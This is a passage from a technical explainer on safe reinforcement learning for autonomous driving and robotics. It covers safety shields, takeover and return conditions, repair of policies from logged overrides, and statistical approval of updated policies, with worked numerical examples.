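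In two other simulations, a pendulum and an artificial pancreas, retraining eliminated unrecoverable proposals from all 1,000 test runs. The researchers had deliberately cut the initial training short in both, which left many easy mistakes to correct.

### Repair from recorded overrides

Engineers can also leave the policy unchanged on the road and retrain it later from the logs. Zhou, Gao and colleagues studied this in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) for a policy whose original training data and reward function are no longer available.

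Their simpler method, naive repair, runs the policy with a safety controller and records every state and executed action. It trains the policy to reproduce these actions, then repeats the cycle until the safety controller no longer intervenes. Like other policies that copy corrections, this one also inherits their cost in performance. Zhou and colleagues prove a limit on this cost for a drive of H steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1 and the original policy was the best possible for its task:

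extra cost ≤ ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2

Here ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities that a drive contains overrides in at least one, two and three states. For H = 100 and probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the limit is about 15.9. Because ε₃ is multiplied by 4,950 and ε₁ by only 100, repeated overrides in one drive can raise the limit considerably.

Their better method looks for the safe drive that is closest to what the old policy would have done:

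minimise Σ‖π_new(s) − π_old(s)‖², with every state s on the drive safe

The method starts with drives from a naively repaired policy, which are already safe. An optimiser adjusts these drives to match the old policy's choices as closely as the safety limits allow, and the repaired policy then trains on the adjusted drives. These steps repeat until the difference from the old policy stops shrinking.

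Zhou and colleagues tested both methods in the CARLA simulator, using a policy that had learned from manual driving at 8 m/s. The policy drove a car around a roundabout with a patch of frictionless ice. Under the original policy, the car slid out of its lane and kept driving outside it. With the safety controller, the car returned to the lane, but its speed fell as low as 1.2 m/s. After naive repair, the policy recovered without help, and the car's lowest speed was 2.4 m/s. After the more careful repair, the lowest speed was 5.2 m/s and the car stayed closer to the middle of the lane.

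After the ice was removed, the naively repaired policy steered towards the centre of the roundabout and briefly crossed the inner edge of its lane, probably because it had learned to steer inwards at that spot. The other policy stayed in the middle of its lane. The naive repair would have looked successful in a test with the ice still in place.

The safety controller took 0.39 seconds on average to compute its output, but the car needed a new command every 0.03 seconds, so the controller was too slow to protect a real car. The policy took 0.0003 seconds, which is a practical reason to want one that rarely needs the safety controller.

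### A teacher on the real machine

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) trains the policy on the physical machine, without simulated samples. The learned policy, called the student, drives inside an inner part of the safe region. When the machine reaches the edge of this part, the teacher, a controller built on a physical model, takes over and steers it back in. The teacher recomputes its control rule from the latest sensor data at each takeover.

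The student's experience goes into one replay buffer and the teacher's into another. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes a forerunner of this design that kept the teacher in control for a set time, partly to gather enough examples of safe driving.

The mixture in each training batch depends on how close the machine is to danger at that moment. Of N samples, the number from the teacher's buffer is

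min{N, ⌈N(ρ₁V(s) + ρ₂)⌉}

where V(s) rises from 0 at the centre of the safe region to 1 at its edge, the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, and the designer chooses ρ₁ and ρ₂. With N = 5, ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 0, a machine halfway up this scale trains on three of the teacher's samples and two of its own. At the edge, all five come from the teacher. Dangerous situations are rare in the data, and ordinary random sampling would seldom pick them.

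In one experiment, a four-legged robot trained in a simulator to walk at 0.6 m/s had to walk at 0.35 m/s in a real room. Mao and colleagues switched the teacher off in the first and twentieth runs, and report that the robot had learned to walk safely by the twentieth, after five minutes of practice. They give no success rate for this demonstration. In simulated rough terrain, the trained system completed a course in 45.3 seconds, compared with 55.5 seconds for the teacher alone. A neural Simplex system collided on the same course.

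Real-DRL performed less well in a later comparison. In *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026) ran it on a four-legged robot on a forest path, with a policy that had to turn camera and sensor data directly into movement. The robot completed 10 of 20 runs, lost its balance in seven and collided in two. The safety proof for the teacher assumes a limit on the difference between the teacher's physical model and the real machine, and on a path of loose stones the difference may well exceed that limit.

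The new method, CogRun, completed 19 of the 20 runs. It favours samples that resemble the robot's present situation, are recent, or belong to a kind that occurs often. It also blends the teacher's past actions into the student's command as the robot approaches its safety limits. In tests on a simulated off-road vehicle, the new sampling earned higher rewards than random sampling, and the blending raised them further. Two of CogRun's three authors also designed Real-DRL, which makes the poor result for Real-DRL more credible, though they were still testing their own method.

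When the policy trains on board, a slow update must also never delay the brakes. Cai and colleagues run the safety controller on the main processor 200 times a second and the learning on a separate graphics processor 20 times a second.

### Removing the shield gradually

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) use the shield as a temporary aid in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. Their agents choose among a few actions in tasks where they cannot observe the full state, and the shield removes the unsafe actions before each choice. It also speeds up learning, because the agent spends no time in parts of the task that end in failure. After an initial learning phase, Carr and colleagues slowly withdraw the shield, and they report that the agents remain safe and keep their better performance.

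This seems to contradict the experiments with the game Snake, in which shielded training often left agents less safe without the shield. Gradual removal may explain part of the difference. If a simulator lets through one unsafe proposal in ten, then one in five, the policy can learn from the consequences of its mistakes during training. The tasks and the shields also differ, so comparing the two results cannot confirm this explanation.

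Carr and colleagues recommend phasing out a shield when it is too cautious, for instance where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but does no serious harm. On a public road, a car that enters a forbidden state could do serious harm. Engineers could phase out the shield in a simulator and restore it for the road, but by then the policy might have learned to drive closer to the limits than the shield permits.

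### A buffer full of emergencies

Takeovers cover a narrow range of driving. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s stops in 2.5 seconds. If it then waits behind the van for 30 seconds, the takeover produces 325 samples at 10 per second, and the car is stationary in 300 of them. Only a few show the fast approach that caused the problem, and none shows the car following a bend or merging.

The rover's takeovers must have been similar. It could stop from top speed in half a second, but in runs with a takeover the backup controller drove for nearly 16 seconds on average. The controller must have spent most of that time turning and moving off in a safe direction. Collecting samples while the policy drives partly corrects this imbalance, although the updates still come in bursts after something has gone wrong.

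The imbalance can do harm because a neural network's outputs share many of the same weights. An update that makes the policy brake near parked vans also slightly changes how it steers through an empty bend. If the batch contains no samples from the bend, nothing corrects that change. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier skills *forgetting*. The policy that cut inside its lane once the ice had gone may be an example, though Zhou and colleagues suggest the cause was overfitting, which means learning the details of the training examples too closely.

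The usual remedy for forgetting is to keep replaying old samples, which is one reason Cao and colleagues give for using a replay buffer. But a buffer has a limited size. The rover's held one million samples, so the roughly 1.4 million new ones probably pushed out everything from the initial training. This did no visible harm, because the rover stayed in the same field. A car that spent a winter in one city could lose its ability to drive on motorways in the same way.

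Cai and colleagues warn that outdated experience makes learning less efficient when the surroundings change, so their method favours recent samples. But age alone is a crude way to decide what to keep. Once a car's brakes have worn, its old braking records are misleading because they show stopping distances it can no longer manage, though its old records of steering at constant speed are still good. Engineers would need to know which records a change has made wrong.

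### Values that are too high or too low

An update can also damage a policy if the value estimates it relies on are wrong. Suppose three manoeuvres are all worth 10, but the network estimates them at 8, 10 and 13. Training moves the policy towards the third, whose value is the most overestimated. Normally the car then tries that manoeuvre and gets a return of 10, which lowers the estimate. If a shield always replaces the manoeuvre, the estimate stays at 13 unless a penalty or a simulated sample corrects it.

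Estimates that are too low can also make a policy give up good habits during retraining. A policy that starts from recorded drives often has deliberately low value estimates, because the recordings contain no evidence about most other actions. Suppose its usual way round a parked van is worth 50 but is estimated at 20. If it tries a clumsier way during retraining and earns 30, the clumsier way looks better and the policy switches to it.

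In SOAR-Flow, Li and colleagues address both errors with what they call value calibration. It extends an earlier method, Cal-QL, and works as follows:

1. When a drive ends, the software computes for each step t the return that the car actually collected from there on, b = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … This includes rewards from steps where the filter corrected the policy.
2. Two value networks each estimate the return of an action as a bell curve, with a mean Q and a standard deviation σ.
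3. For each recorded state, the algorithm samples actions that the current policy might choose and lowers their values. It pushes hard if the estimate is well above b and hardly at all if it is well below.
4. It raises the value of the action that the car executed in that state.
5. It also fits the value of the executed action to the reward that followed and the estimated return from the next state, assuming that the filter will check the next action too.
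6. As training goes on, steps 3 and 4 count for less and less.

For each network, training minimises

β(G − Q_exec) + (Y − Q_exec)²/(2σ_exec²) + log σ_exec

averaged over the samples. Q_exec and σ_exec describe the executed action. Y is the target from step 5, and β is the weight that shrinks over time. G carries the downward push on the policy's own choices:

G = b + (Q − b)Φ(ν) + σφ(ν), with ν = (Q − b)/σ

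Φ(ν) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below ν, and φ(ν) is the height of the bell curve at ν. The strength of the push is the slope of G with respect to Q, which is simply Φ(ν). Cal-QL uses the larger of Q and b in place of G, so its push switches abruptly between full strength and nothing. With b = 50 and σ = 10, the two compare like this:

| Estimated value Q | Push in Cal-QL | Push in SOAR-Flow |
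|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 55 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 45 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.02 |

An inflated estimate of 70 comes down in both. An estimate of 30 is already below the return the car has actually earned, so it doesn't need lowering, and the good behavior keeps its value. Between these cases, SOAR-Flow varies the downward push smoothly, and more gradually where the network is less certain of the return.

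A weakness of the reference b is that it measures how well the car drove with the filter's help. Step 5 relies on the filter giving the same help in future. The calibrated values therefore describe the policy and its filter together.

Li and colleagues tested the calibration in the MetaDrive simulator, with five training runs for each version. The policy's average return was 309.1 before retraining. It rose to 352.3 with the full method, to 348.0 with the abrupt push, and to 338.0 without calibration. So calibration accounts for about a third of the improvement, and the smoothing accounts for a small part of that third.

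In the same experiments, retraining made a baseline called Flow-Q-only worse. Its return fell to 278.2, and its share of safe arrivals with the filter off dropped from 70% to 42%. The version without calibration still improved on its starting point, so calibration cannot be the only thing that prevents such a decline. As with the rover, retraining and testing used the same set of road layouts.

### When the one-step model is wrong

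In the Neural Simplex Architecture, the same kind of model can both check the policy's proposals and predict their results for retraining, so an error in the model affects both. On the wet road, for example, the car can brake at only 6 m/s², but the model still assumes 8. At 20 m/s, the check allows coasting until the van is 29.0 metres away, although the car needs 37.3 metres. Every proposal to coast between these distances enters the buffer as safe, with the full reward for progress.

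If the shield is wrong, retraining teaches the policy the same mistake. The override rate may even fall, because the policy learns to satisfy the shield's faulty test. Phan and colleagues leave differences between the model and the real system to future work.

Prediction is even harder in traffic, because the model must estimate how an approaching lorry would have reacted if the car had pulled out. Real-DRL avoids this problem by learning only from executed actions, but its student then gets no sample of what its own proposed action would have done during a takeover.

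A small model error need not be dangerous if the shield allows for it. Li and colleagues prove a limit for barrier functions. Suppose the shield requires the spare distance h to keep at least a share ρ of its value at each step, and the real car falls short of this by at most ε. Then after t steps

hₜ ≥ ρᵗh₀ − ε(1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.9 and an error of 5 centimetres per step, the car can exceed its limit by at most half a metre, so an extra half-metre of margin is enough. The result holds only if the filter can always find a permitted command, and ε has to be known in advance.

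Zhou and colleagues also used an inexact model, a simplified description of how a car steers, and their repair still worked. However, their safety rule gave the car five seconds to return to its lane, which leaves far more room for error than a stop with 20 centimetres to spare.

Takeovers can reveal a wrong model. The vehicle actually carries out the backup controller's commands, so the software can compare the predicted result of each one with what the sensors measure. Real-DRL includes a mechanism of this kind, which estimates the model's error while the machine runs and adjusts the teacher's actions to compensate. On the wet road, the model would predict that one step of full braking reduces the car's speed by 0.8 m/s, but the sensors would measure a reduction of only 0.6 m/s. The software could then stop adding simulated samples to the buffer until someone has corrected the model.

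## When control returns to the learned policy

The simplest way to end a takeover is to return control to the policy as soon as one of its proposed actions passes the override check. In the parked van example, this rule makes the car move jerkily.

The backup controller takes over 27.2 metres from the van at 20 m/s, with 20 centimetres to spare, and full braking keeps the spare distance constant. If the policy keeps proposing to coast, the shield rejects the proposal until the car has almost stopped. At 19.2 m/s, for example, one step of coasting would use up 1.92 metres. After 2.3 seconds, the car has slowed to 1.6 m/s and coasting would use only 16 of the 20 centimetres, so the policy drives again for one step. Its next proposal fails, and the backup controller stops the car 2.04 metres from the van. If the policy then proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the proposal passes, the car moves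 forward about a centimetre, and the shield overrides the next proposal. This happens three times before the spare distance runs out.

The policy may also repeat the mistake that caused the takeover. An unchanged network gives the same command in the same state, so it will coast towards the next parked van too. The Neural Simplex Architecture retrains the network during the takeover, and Phan and colleagues expect it not to repeat its old mistakes when it regains control. But a takeover of one step allows only one update, and their rover's policy needed tens of thousands of updates to improve much.

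Both problems call for a return condition that is stricter than merely passing the safety check. Whichever controller is driving then keeps control in the states between the override and return boundaries. Engineers call this effect *hysteresis*. A thermostat that switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 works the same way.

### A trial run in simulation

Phan and colleagues propose two return conditions. In the first, the software lets the current version of the policy drive a model of the car for T steps, starting from the car's present state, and applies the override test at each step. Control returns only if the shield would override nothing at any of the states

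s′ₜ, s′ₜ₊₁, …, s′ₜ₊T, where s′ₜ = sₜ and s′ₖ₊₁ = f(s′ₖ, π(s′ₖ))

Here π is the current policy and f is the model of how the car moves. If the model is right, a policy that passes will drive for more than T steps before the next override, so control cannot switch at every step.

This test doesn't account for anything beyond the horizon. Suppose the backup controller has just dealt with a car that cut in, and the autonomous car is now travelling at 20 m/s, 50 metres from the parked van. With T = 10, the simulated car coasts to 30 metres from the van without an override, so the policy gets control, but the shield overrides it 1.1 seconds later.

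A longer horizon would catch this case, but it requires predicting what other drivers will do. When the next state is uncertain, the simulator can be replaced with a model checker, a program that systematically works through the possible outcomes. Phan and colleagues warn that this may take a lot of computation.

They contrast their test with an earlier design that returns control only if the system will be safe for the next two steps whatever the controller does. That rule is more cautious than necessary because it doesn't depend on what the policy would propose.

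### A fixed clearance

The second condition uses the distance from the present state s to the nearest state in which the shield would override the policy:

inf{ d(s, s′) : the shield overrides the policy in s′ } > ε

The infimum, inf, is in effect the smallest of these distances, and ε is the clearance the designer requires. The paper prints a supremum, the largest distance, but Phan and colleagues cannot mean this, because it would let a rover that is about to touch one obstacle return to its policy if another obstacle were five metres away. Their description, "sufficiently far" from the switching boundary, requires the infimum, and so does their formula for the rover.

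The rover has to be able to stop 0.2 metres short of any obstacle. Braking from its top speed of 0.8 m/s takes another 0.2 metres, and the formula adds a centimetre because an obstacle can protrude between two sensor beams. At top speed, the shield therefore overrides any command that would bring the rover closer than 0.41 metres. To return control, the rover needs

5 × 0.8 m/s × 0.1 s + 0.2 m + 0.2 m + 0.01 m = 0.81 m

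The first term is the farthest the rover can travel in five steps, so the policy cannot trigger an override in its first five checks, however badly it drives.

This condition is always calculated for top speed. A stationary rover could be as close as 0.21 metres to an obstacle and still be in a recoverable state, but it needs 0.81 metres of clearance before the policy may drive. Braking alone would never get it that far away, so the backup controller stops the rover, picks a safe heading at random, turns, and drives until it has enough clearance. If another obstacle gets in the way, the controller repeats the process. A return condition like this only works if the backup controller can reach the states that satisfy it.

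### Stuck behind the van

For a car with a top speed of 20 m/s, the same formula gives a required clearance of 37 metres, made up of 10 for the five steps, 25 for braking and 2 for the margin. The backup controller in the example can only brake, and it leaves the car 2.2 metres behind the van. Control therefore never returns to the policy unless the van drives off or a person intervenes.

Replacing the top speed with the car's current speed lowers the required clearance to 2.31 metres, because a stationary car that accelerates at 2 m/s² for five steps covers 25 centimetres and then needs about 6 more to stop. The car is still 11 centimetres too close for control to return. Leaving out the acceleration would lower the requirement to 2 metres and return control at once, but the policy could then trigger an override within those five steps.

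The simulated trial is more useful because its result depends on what the policy proposes. If the policy proposes to drive straight on, the simulated car fails its fifth check and the backup controller keeps control. (With T = 2 there would be only three checks, the simulated car would pass them all, and the stutter would come back.) If the policy proposes to wait, or to reverse a little before pulling out, no override occurs in the trial and control returns to the policy. Retraining can therefore free the car, which it cannot do under the rover's formula because that formula does not depend on the network.

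Phan and colleagues report that the values of T and ε made little difference in their experiments. That may be true of a rover that can turn round in an open field, but poorly chosen values are much more likely to cause problems in a queue of traffic.

### What a bad return condition costs

Phan and colleagues emphasise that a return condition affects performance but not safety. Even if the policy regained control at every step, each action it proposed would still go through the override test, so the car would stay in the recoverable set however often control switched.

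Returning control too early makes the ride jerky and cuts the retraining short. Returning it too late can cause problems that the shield's definition of safety may leave out. In the artificial pancreas, the backup controller switches off the insulin pump, and the policy resumes control if the simulation shows no override within T = 10. With the pump off, too much insulin cannot push blood sugar dangerously low, but blood sugar can climb too high. The recoverable set in that study accounts only for low blood sugar, so a pump left off all day would count as safe. Similarly, a car stopped in a traffic lane for half an hour would pass every check for collisions with the van.

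The safety argument holds only while the override test is switched on and correct. On the wet road from the earlier example, the simulated trial contains the same error as the override test, so it can return control when the car is already unable to stop. Frequent returns also make safety depend more on the test, because each unsafe action the policy proposes is another one the test might miss.

### Real-DRL's inner region

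Real-DRL decides when to switch control based only on the vehicle's state, not the proposed action. Mao and colleagues define the safe set by limits on quantities such as the vehicle's position in its lane. Multiplying every limit by a factor η between 0 and 1 gives a smaller region inside the safe set, called the student's self-learning region.

Suppose a car may stray up to 1 metre from the middle of its lane and η is 0.6. The student drives while the car is within 60 centimetres of the middle, and the teacher takes over when the car reaches that limit. The remaining 40 centimetres are a buffer for delays from computation, communication and the steering mechanism.

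Mao and colleagues count the teacher's control as safe only if it keeps the car inside the outer limits, keeps its commands within the permitted range, and returns the car to the self-learning region by the end of its period of control. The teacher steers for a point further in, found by multiplying the state at the takeover by another factor, χ. With χ = 0.5, the target is 30 centimetres from the middle.

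However, the algorithm returns control as soon as a reading falls inside the self-learning region, and that reading could be 59 centimetres. Takeover and return therefore happen at the same boundary, so a student that still drifts outwards will cross it again almost immediately. An earlier version of this design had a fixed takeover time, which gave some protection against such repeated switching. In Real-DRL, the protection has to come from learning, which continues whether the student or the teacher is driving. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, the teacher was rarely active after 50 practice runs. The other tests used four-legged robots, so it is not known how often control would switch in a car.

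### SAGE's moving threshold

SAGE has no fixed boundary in the state space. Hu and colleagues train a set of neural networks to predict what will follow from the policy's action over a short period, and combine two of the results into a risk score that they call fear:

F = βĉ + (1 − β)σ̂

Here ĉ is the predicted probability of a safety violation, σ̂ measures how uncertain the networks are, and β sets the balance between them. The expert takes over when F exceeds a threshold τ, which moves with the novelty of the situation:

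τ = τ_max − ρ(C)(τ_max − τ_min)

C is the gap between the state the networks predicted and the state that followed. The function ρ puts C on a common scale by comparing it with recent gaps.

Suppose β is 0.5, the predicted probability of a violation is 0.2 and the uncertainty is 0.4, so F is 0.3. The threshold τ ranges from 0.2 to 0.6. On a familiar road with ρ = 0.25, τ is 0.5 and the policy drives. In a place where the predictions have been poor and ρ = 0.9, τ is 0.24, so the expert takes over even though F is still 0.3.

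The expert takes over and hands back control at the same risk threshold, and a risk score from neural networks can jump from one step to the next. To prevent rapid switching, the expert keeps control for a short minimum time after each takeover. The right length depends on the manoeuvre. An emergency stop from 20 m/s takes 2.5 seconds, while a small steering correction may be over in half a second.

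This rule has no separate override test behind it, so Phan and colleagues' argument does not apply. If the networks underestimate the risk, control returns too early and the same networks have to detect the mistake. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the score can be wrong when sensors fail or a scene is very unusual, and they do not claim that SAGE guarantees safety.

### Returning control by degrees

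Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, avoid a single moment of return. Their system, AutoSafe, executes a mixture of the two commands:

a = (1 − λ)a_policy + λa_safe

The weight λ rises towards 1 as risk increases and falls back to 0 as the risk passes. One objection to last-moment switching is that the abrupt change makes the value estimates less reliable near the boundary.

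Under a simplified model, the smallest sufficient weight is

λ = (kσ − μ)/(m_safe − μ + kσ)

with negative results set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. In this formula, μ is the average safety margin of the policy's actions and σ their spread, m_safe is the margin of the safe action, and k says how cautious to be. Suppose μ and σ are both 1 metre, the safe action leaves 5 metres, and k is 2, which allows roughly a 2% chance of an unsafe action. Then λ is 1/6. Once the policy's average margin reaches 2 metres, λ is 0 and the policy has full control again.

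A mixture of two safe commands can be unsafe in traffic, though. Steering left round the van is safe, and so is braking behind it, but doing half of each may take the car into the van's corner. The mathematics ensures only that the vehicle can physically carry out the mixed command. AutoSafe can also keep a hard check for unsafe actions, which it would need in traffic. Its physical test was on a cart-pole, where the only choice is how hard to push the cart left or right.

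### Where the policy can manage alone

In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) base the decision on whether the policy could keep the car safe indefinitely. They leave the original policy π unchanged and train a second network that corrects π's output when necessary.

The *feasible set* of π contains every state from which the car stays safe forever if π drives. The *recoverable set* of π contains the states outside the feasible set from which some correction can bring the car safely back into it in finite time. A backup controller has a different recoverable set. For example, a car that can stop safely on a slip road but cannot get back to a situation π can handle is recoverable for the backup controller but not for π.

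Suppose π holds its speed until the van is 40 metres away and then brakes at 4 m/s². It can stop in time and keep the 2-metre margin only if that speed is at most 17.4 m/s.

| Distance to van, speed | If π drives | With the best correction | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m, 16 m/s | Stops in time | None needed | Feasible |
| 100 m, 20 m/s | Hits the van | Brakes to 16.8 m/s in 0.4 s, then π stops in time | Recoverable |
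| 20 m, 20 m/s | Hits the van at 15.5 m/s | Hits the van at 8.9 m/s | Neither |

In the second row, the car is in no immediate danger. An ordinary shield would let π drive until the van was 14.5 metres away, then brake fully. Guan and Li's method corrects the car's speed at 100 metres and returns control less than half a second later. It makes the correction as fast as possible, without allowing for comfort, so the passengers would feel the car brake sharply on an apparently clear road.

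To find the feasible set, the method starts with all states that are safe at present and removes those from which π leads to an unsafe state at the next step. It then removes the states that lead to the ones just removed, and so on. F(s) is 1 for the states that remain and 0 for all others. A second function measures how quickly the car can get back:

G(s) = βⁿ if the fastest safe return to the feasible set takes n steps, and 0 if there is none

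β is a discount factor below 1, so with β = 0.99 a return in four steps gives G = 0.96. The executed command is

π(s) + g(s)δ(s)

where δ is the correction and g is a gate that is either open (1) or closed (0). The gate opens when F = 0 and G > 0, and it closes when F = 1. Otherwise it stays as it is.

If the sets are exact, this rule solves the problem of back-and-forth switching. The gate closes only when the car is in the feasible set, and π never takes the car out of that set by itself, so only a new disturbance can open the gate again. Guan and Li prove that the car stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in one of the two sets. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, in which a state and an action determine the next state.

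The third row of the table shows a case where the rule works badly. G is 0, so a closed gate stays closed and π brakes only gently, hitting the van at 15.5 m/s. Full braking would have reduced the impact speed to 8.9 m/s. A car using this method would still need an ordinary emergency brake.

### Estimates in place of the exact sets

Nobody can compute these sets exactly for real traffic, so neural networks estimate F and G. Guan and Li train the network for F on simulated drives of limited length. If π completes a drive without colliding or leaving the road, every state in it counts as feasible, even if a crash would have followed a second later.

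The gate opens when the estimate of F is below 0.3 and that of G is at least 0.1, and closes when the estimate of F rises above 0.9. The wide gap between 0.3 and 0.9 helps keep noisy estimates from repeatedly opening and closing the gate. The threshold for G is harder to interpret because, with the discount factor of 0.99 that Guan and Li use in training, a value of 0.1 could mean either a certain recovery in 229 steps or a 10% chance of immediate recovery.

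One simulated drive from nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving, shows how the estimates can mislead. A car approached a red light while another vehicle was entering its path from the side. The gate was open from 9.0 to 9.9 seconds, from 11.4 to 12.3, and from 12.9 to 13.2. The car got through safely, but it crashed when Guan and Li removed the second correction and kept the other two.

The other vehicle was replaying a recorded drive, so its movements were already fixed when the gate closed at 9.9 seconds. The original policy probably could not have kept the car safe from that point, although the network rated the state above 0.9. No system on board could have predicted what the other driver would do, and the gate did reopen in time. But a premature return matters more here than in the Neural Simplex Architecture, where the shield would still check the next command. Guan and Li's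 method has no independent check, so safety then depends on the same two networks detecting the danger soon enough.

The estimates also apply to only one policy. If engineers retrain π, its feasible set changes, and they also have to retrain the networks for F and G before the gate can rely on them. Phan and colleagues' simulated trial always runs the newest version of the network, so it needs no such update.

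## How an updated policy is approved

A return condition determines which controller drives for the next few seconds. Before engineers install a retrained policy across a fleet or use it on busier streets, they need evidence of how it drives over thousands of trips.

### A sequence of tests

A sensible order puts the least dangerous tests first:

| Step | What engineers can learn | What supports it |
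|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode on real cars | Whether the new version's proposals make sense with real sensors | Sha and colleagues' software upgrades of 1995; for driving policies, mostly judgement |
| Shield-off tests in simulation | How the policy drives alone | Experiments by Phan, Hamilton, Pizarro Bejarano and their colleagues |
| Shielded driving on real vehicles | How the policy and shield work together | Experiments with small robots; for public roads, mostly judgement |
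| Decision on wider use | Whether the evidence justifies more authority | Judgement |

The order is also a judgement, because none of these researchers tested the whole sequence.

Suppose the new version runs in shadow mode while the old one drives. The old version starts to brake gently 70 metres from the parked van, while the new version proposes to coast all the way. The log records the disagreement, but the car slows down because the old version is in control, so engineers never see the new version 30 metres from the van at 20 m/s, where its mistake would matter. Waymo (2026), which runs a driverless taxi service, makes a similar criticism of replaying recorded drives, in which the surrounding traffic doesn't react to the tested car. The company therefore relies on closed-loop simulation, where other vehicles do react. Shadow mode can still catch crude errors, such as a version that proposes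 to brake for every shadow on the road.

Testing an updated policy with the shield off is useful even if the vehicle will always drive with it on. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) warn in *SAFEADAPT* that a shield can hide a policy's loss of safe behaviour after an update. How well the policy must drive without the shield is a matter of judgement.

### Reading the measures together

Suppose engineers test the current policy and a candidate on the same 1,000 simulated drives, once with the shield and once without. They also rerun 500 scenarios that earlier versions passed.

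| Measure | Current version | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, shield on | 0 | 0 |
| Collisions, shield off | 8 | 15 |
| Destination reached, shield on | 960 | 905 |
| Destination reached, shield off | 950 | 880 |
| Override rate | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Average size of a correction | 1.5 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Average journey | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Old scenarios passed | 500 | 488 |

The candidate looks worse even though the shield overrides it less than half as often. The shield's corrections are four times as large, so the average correction per time step rises from 0.0075 to 0.012 m/s². The candidate also takes longer to arrive and arrives less often. It now fails 12 old scenarios, which suggests forgetting. The rise from 8 to 15 collisions could be due to chance, but the loss of 55 arrivals with the shield on is too large to be.

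Waymo's release criteria also combine safety with progress. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve. One compares the predicted collision rate at each level of severity with a benchmark based on human drivers and with earlier releases. Another sets target rates for improper stops, slowing without good reason, and stranded cars that need retrieval.

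### Why a lower override rate can mislead

The override rate can fall because the car drives too cautiously. If the shield checks ten actions a second, 36 overrides in an hour of driving are 0.1% of time steps. If the car makes the same trips with the same number of overrides but spends an extra hour waiting at junctions, the rate halves. Overrides per completed trip would not change, so engineers should record that figure too.

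Easier traffic has a similar effect. Suppose the shield overrides a policy in 1% of time steps in dense traffic and in 0.1% on quiet roads. If the car divides its time equally between them, the overall rate is 0.55%. If it then spends 90% of its time on quiet roads, the rate drops to 0.19%, although the policy is the same. Comparing versions on identical scenarios, or separately for each kind of traffic, avoids this error.

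The shield may also have become looser. With the barrier function from the van example, the shield overrides coasting from 33.7 metres when γ = 3, but only from 29 metres when γ = 10. A policy that coasts until 30 metres away and then brakes fully therefore triggers overrides at γ = 3 and none at γ = 10. If the logs contain the state and proposed action at each step, engineers can later run the proposals from both policy versions through the same shield.

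### What 1,000 clean runs prove

If a policy fails in each run with probability p, then 1,000 independent runs all succeed with probability

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

If a policy has about a 0.3% chance of failing on each run with the shield off, it has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 such runs without a failure. Engineers who see no failure in 1,000 of these runs can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate per run. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same bound. A single failure in the 1,000 runs raises the bound to about 0.47%.

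For a fleet, 0.3% is a weak guarantee. If the cars make 10,000 trips a day and each trip resembles a test run, the bound allows up to 30 failures a day for the shield to catch. A bound of one in a million would require about three million runs without a failure, which is feasible only in simulation. Multiplying the policy's failure rate by the shield's would underestimate how often both fail, because the same situation can cause both failures.

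The runs must also be independent. Suppose the 1,000 runs consist of 50 road layouts, each repeated 20 times with slightly different starting speeds. If the layout determines whether the policy fails, the test contains only 50 independent trials, and the bound rises to 5.8%. The rover's 1,000 test runs have a similar weakness because they all took place among the same 12 obstacles.

The bound also does not apply to conditions outside the test. A thousand drives on dry roads leave the failure rate in rain unknown. Even in familiar conditions, a policy can have faults that ordinary drives rarely expose. Prebet and colleagues' second network never crashed in 1,000 unshielded drives but still made unsafe choices in parts of its input range. Both results can be true because the bound concerns how often a drive fails, while the tool searched every possible input.

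### New evidence for each version

Retraining can change how the policy behaves in any situation, so the old version's test results don't apply to the new one. An engineer who tested the rover's policy only before and after its retraining would have missed the temporary decline in between.

Testing each new version of a policy is impractical when the policy is updated on board. A thousand test runs after each of the rover's 71,000 updates would total 71 million runs. The Neural Simplex Architecture omits these tests because it relies on the shield for safety, but engineers who want to relax the shield have to freeze one version of the policy and test it.

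Engineers also weaken the evidence when they reuse test scenarios. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of situations, and it fails ten of 1,000 test scenarios. The engineers retrain it on those ten and run the same set again. The new version may pass every scenario but still fail in nearly 1% of other situations, in which case the 0.3% bound on its failure rate would be wrong.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that an unsafe policy will be approved, even if each attempt uses new scenarios. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. If a team tests up to 20 such versions and releases the first to pass, the chance that one will pass is about 64%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the team would need to require about 2,000 runs without a failure from each candidate.

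Old scenarios are still the right way to check for forgetting. A practical compromise is to keep them as a permanent regression set and reserve new ones for the release decision, ideally telling developers only whether the version passed. Favarò and colleagues describe a partial version of this approach at Waymo, which sets its targets before each evaluation but also uses data from earlier approved configurations when their behaviour is still relevant. This reduces testing but requires a judgement about how similar the two versions are.

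### SafeAdapt's limit on what an update can change

Anisimov and colleagues prove something about an update before it happens. Their method, SafeAdapt, computes how far each weight of a safe policy can move without making the policy choose an unsafe action in its old task. Training then has to stay within those limits:

1. A labelling function marks every action that could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. The software lists all the states that have at least one such action, together with the safe actions in each.
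2. An optimiser looks for the largest box around the current weights in which every possible policy remains safe in all the listed states.
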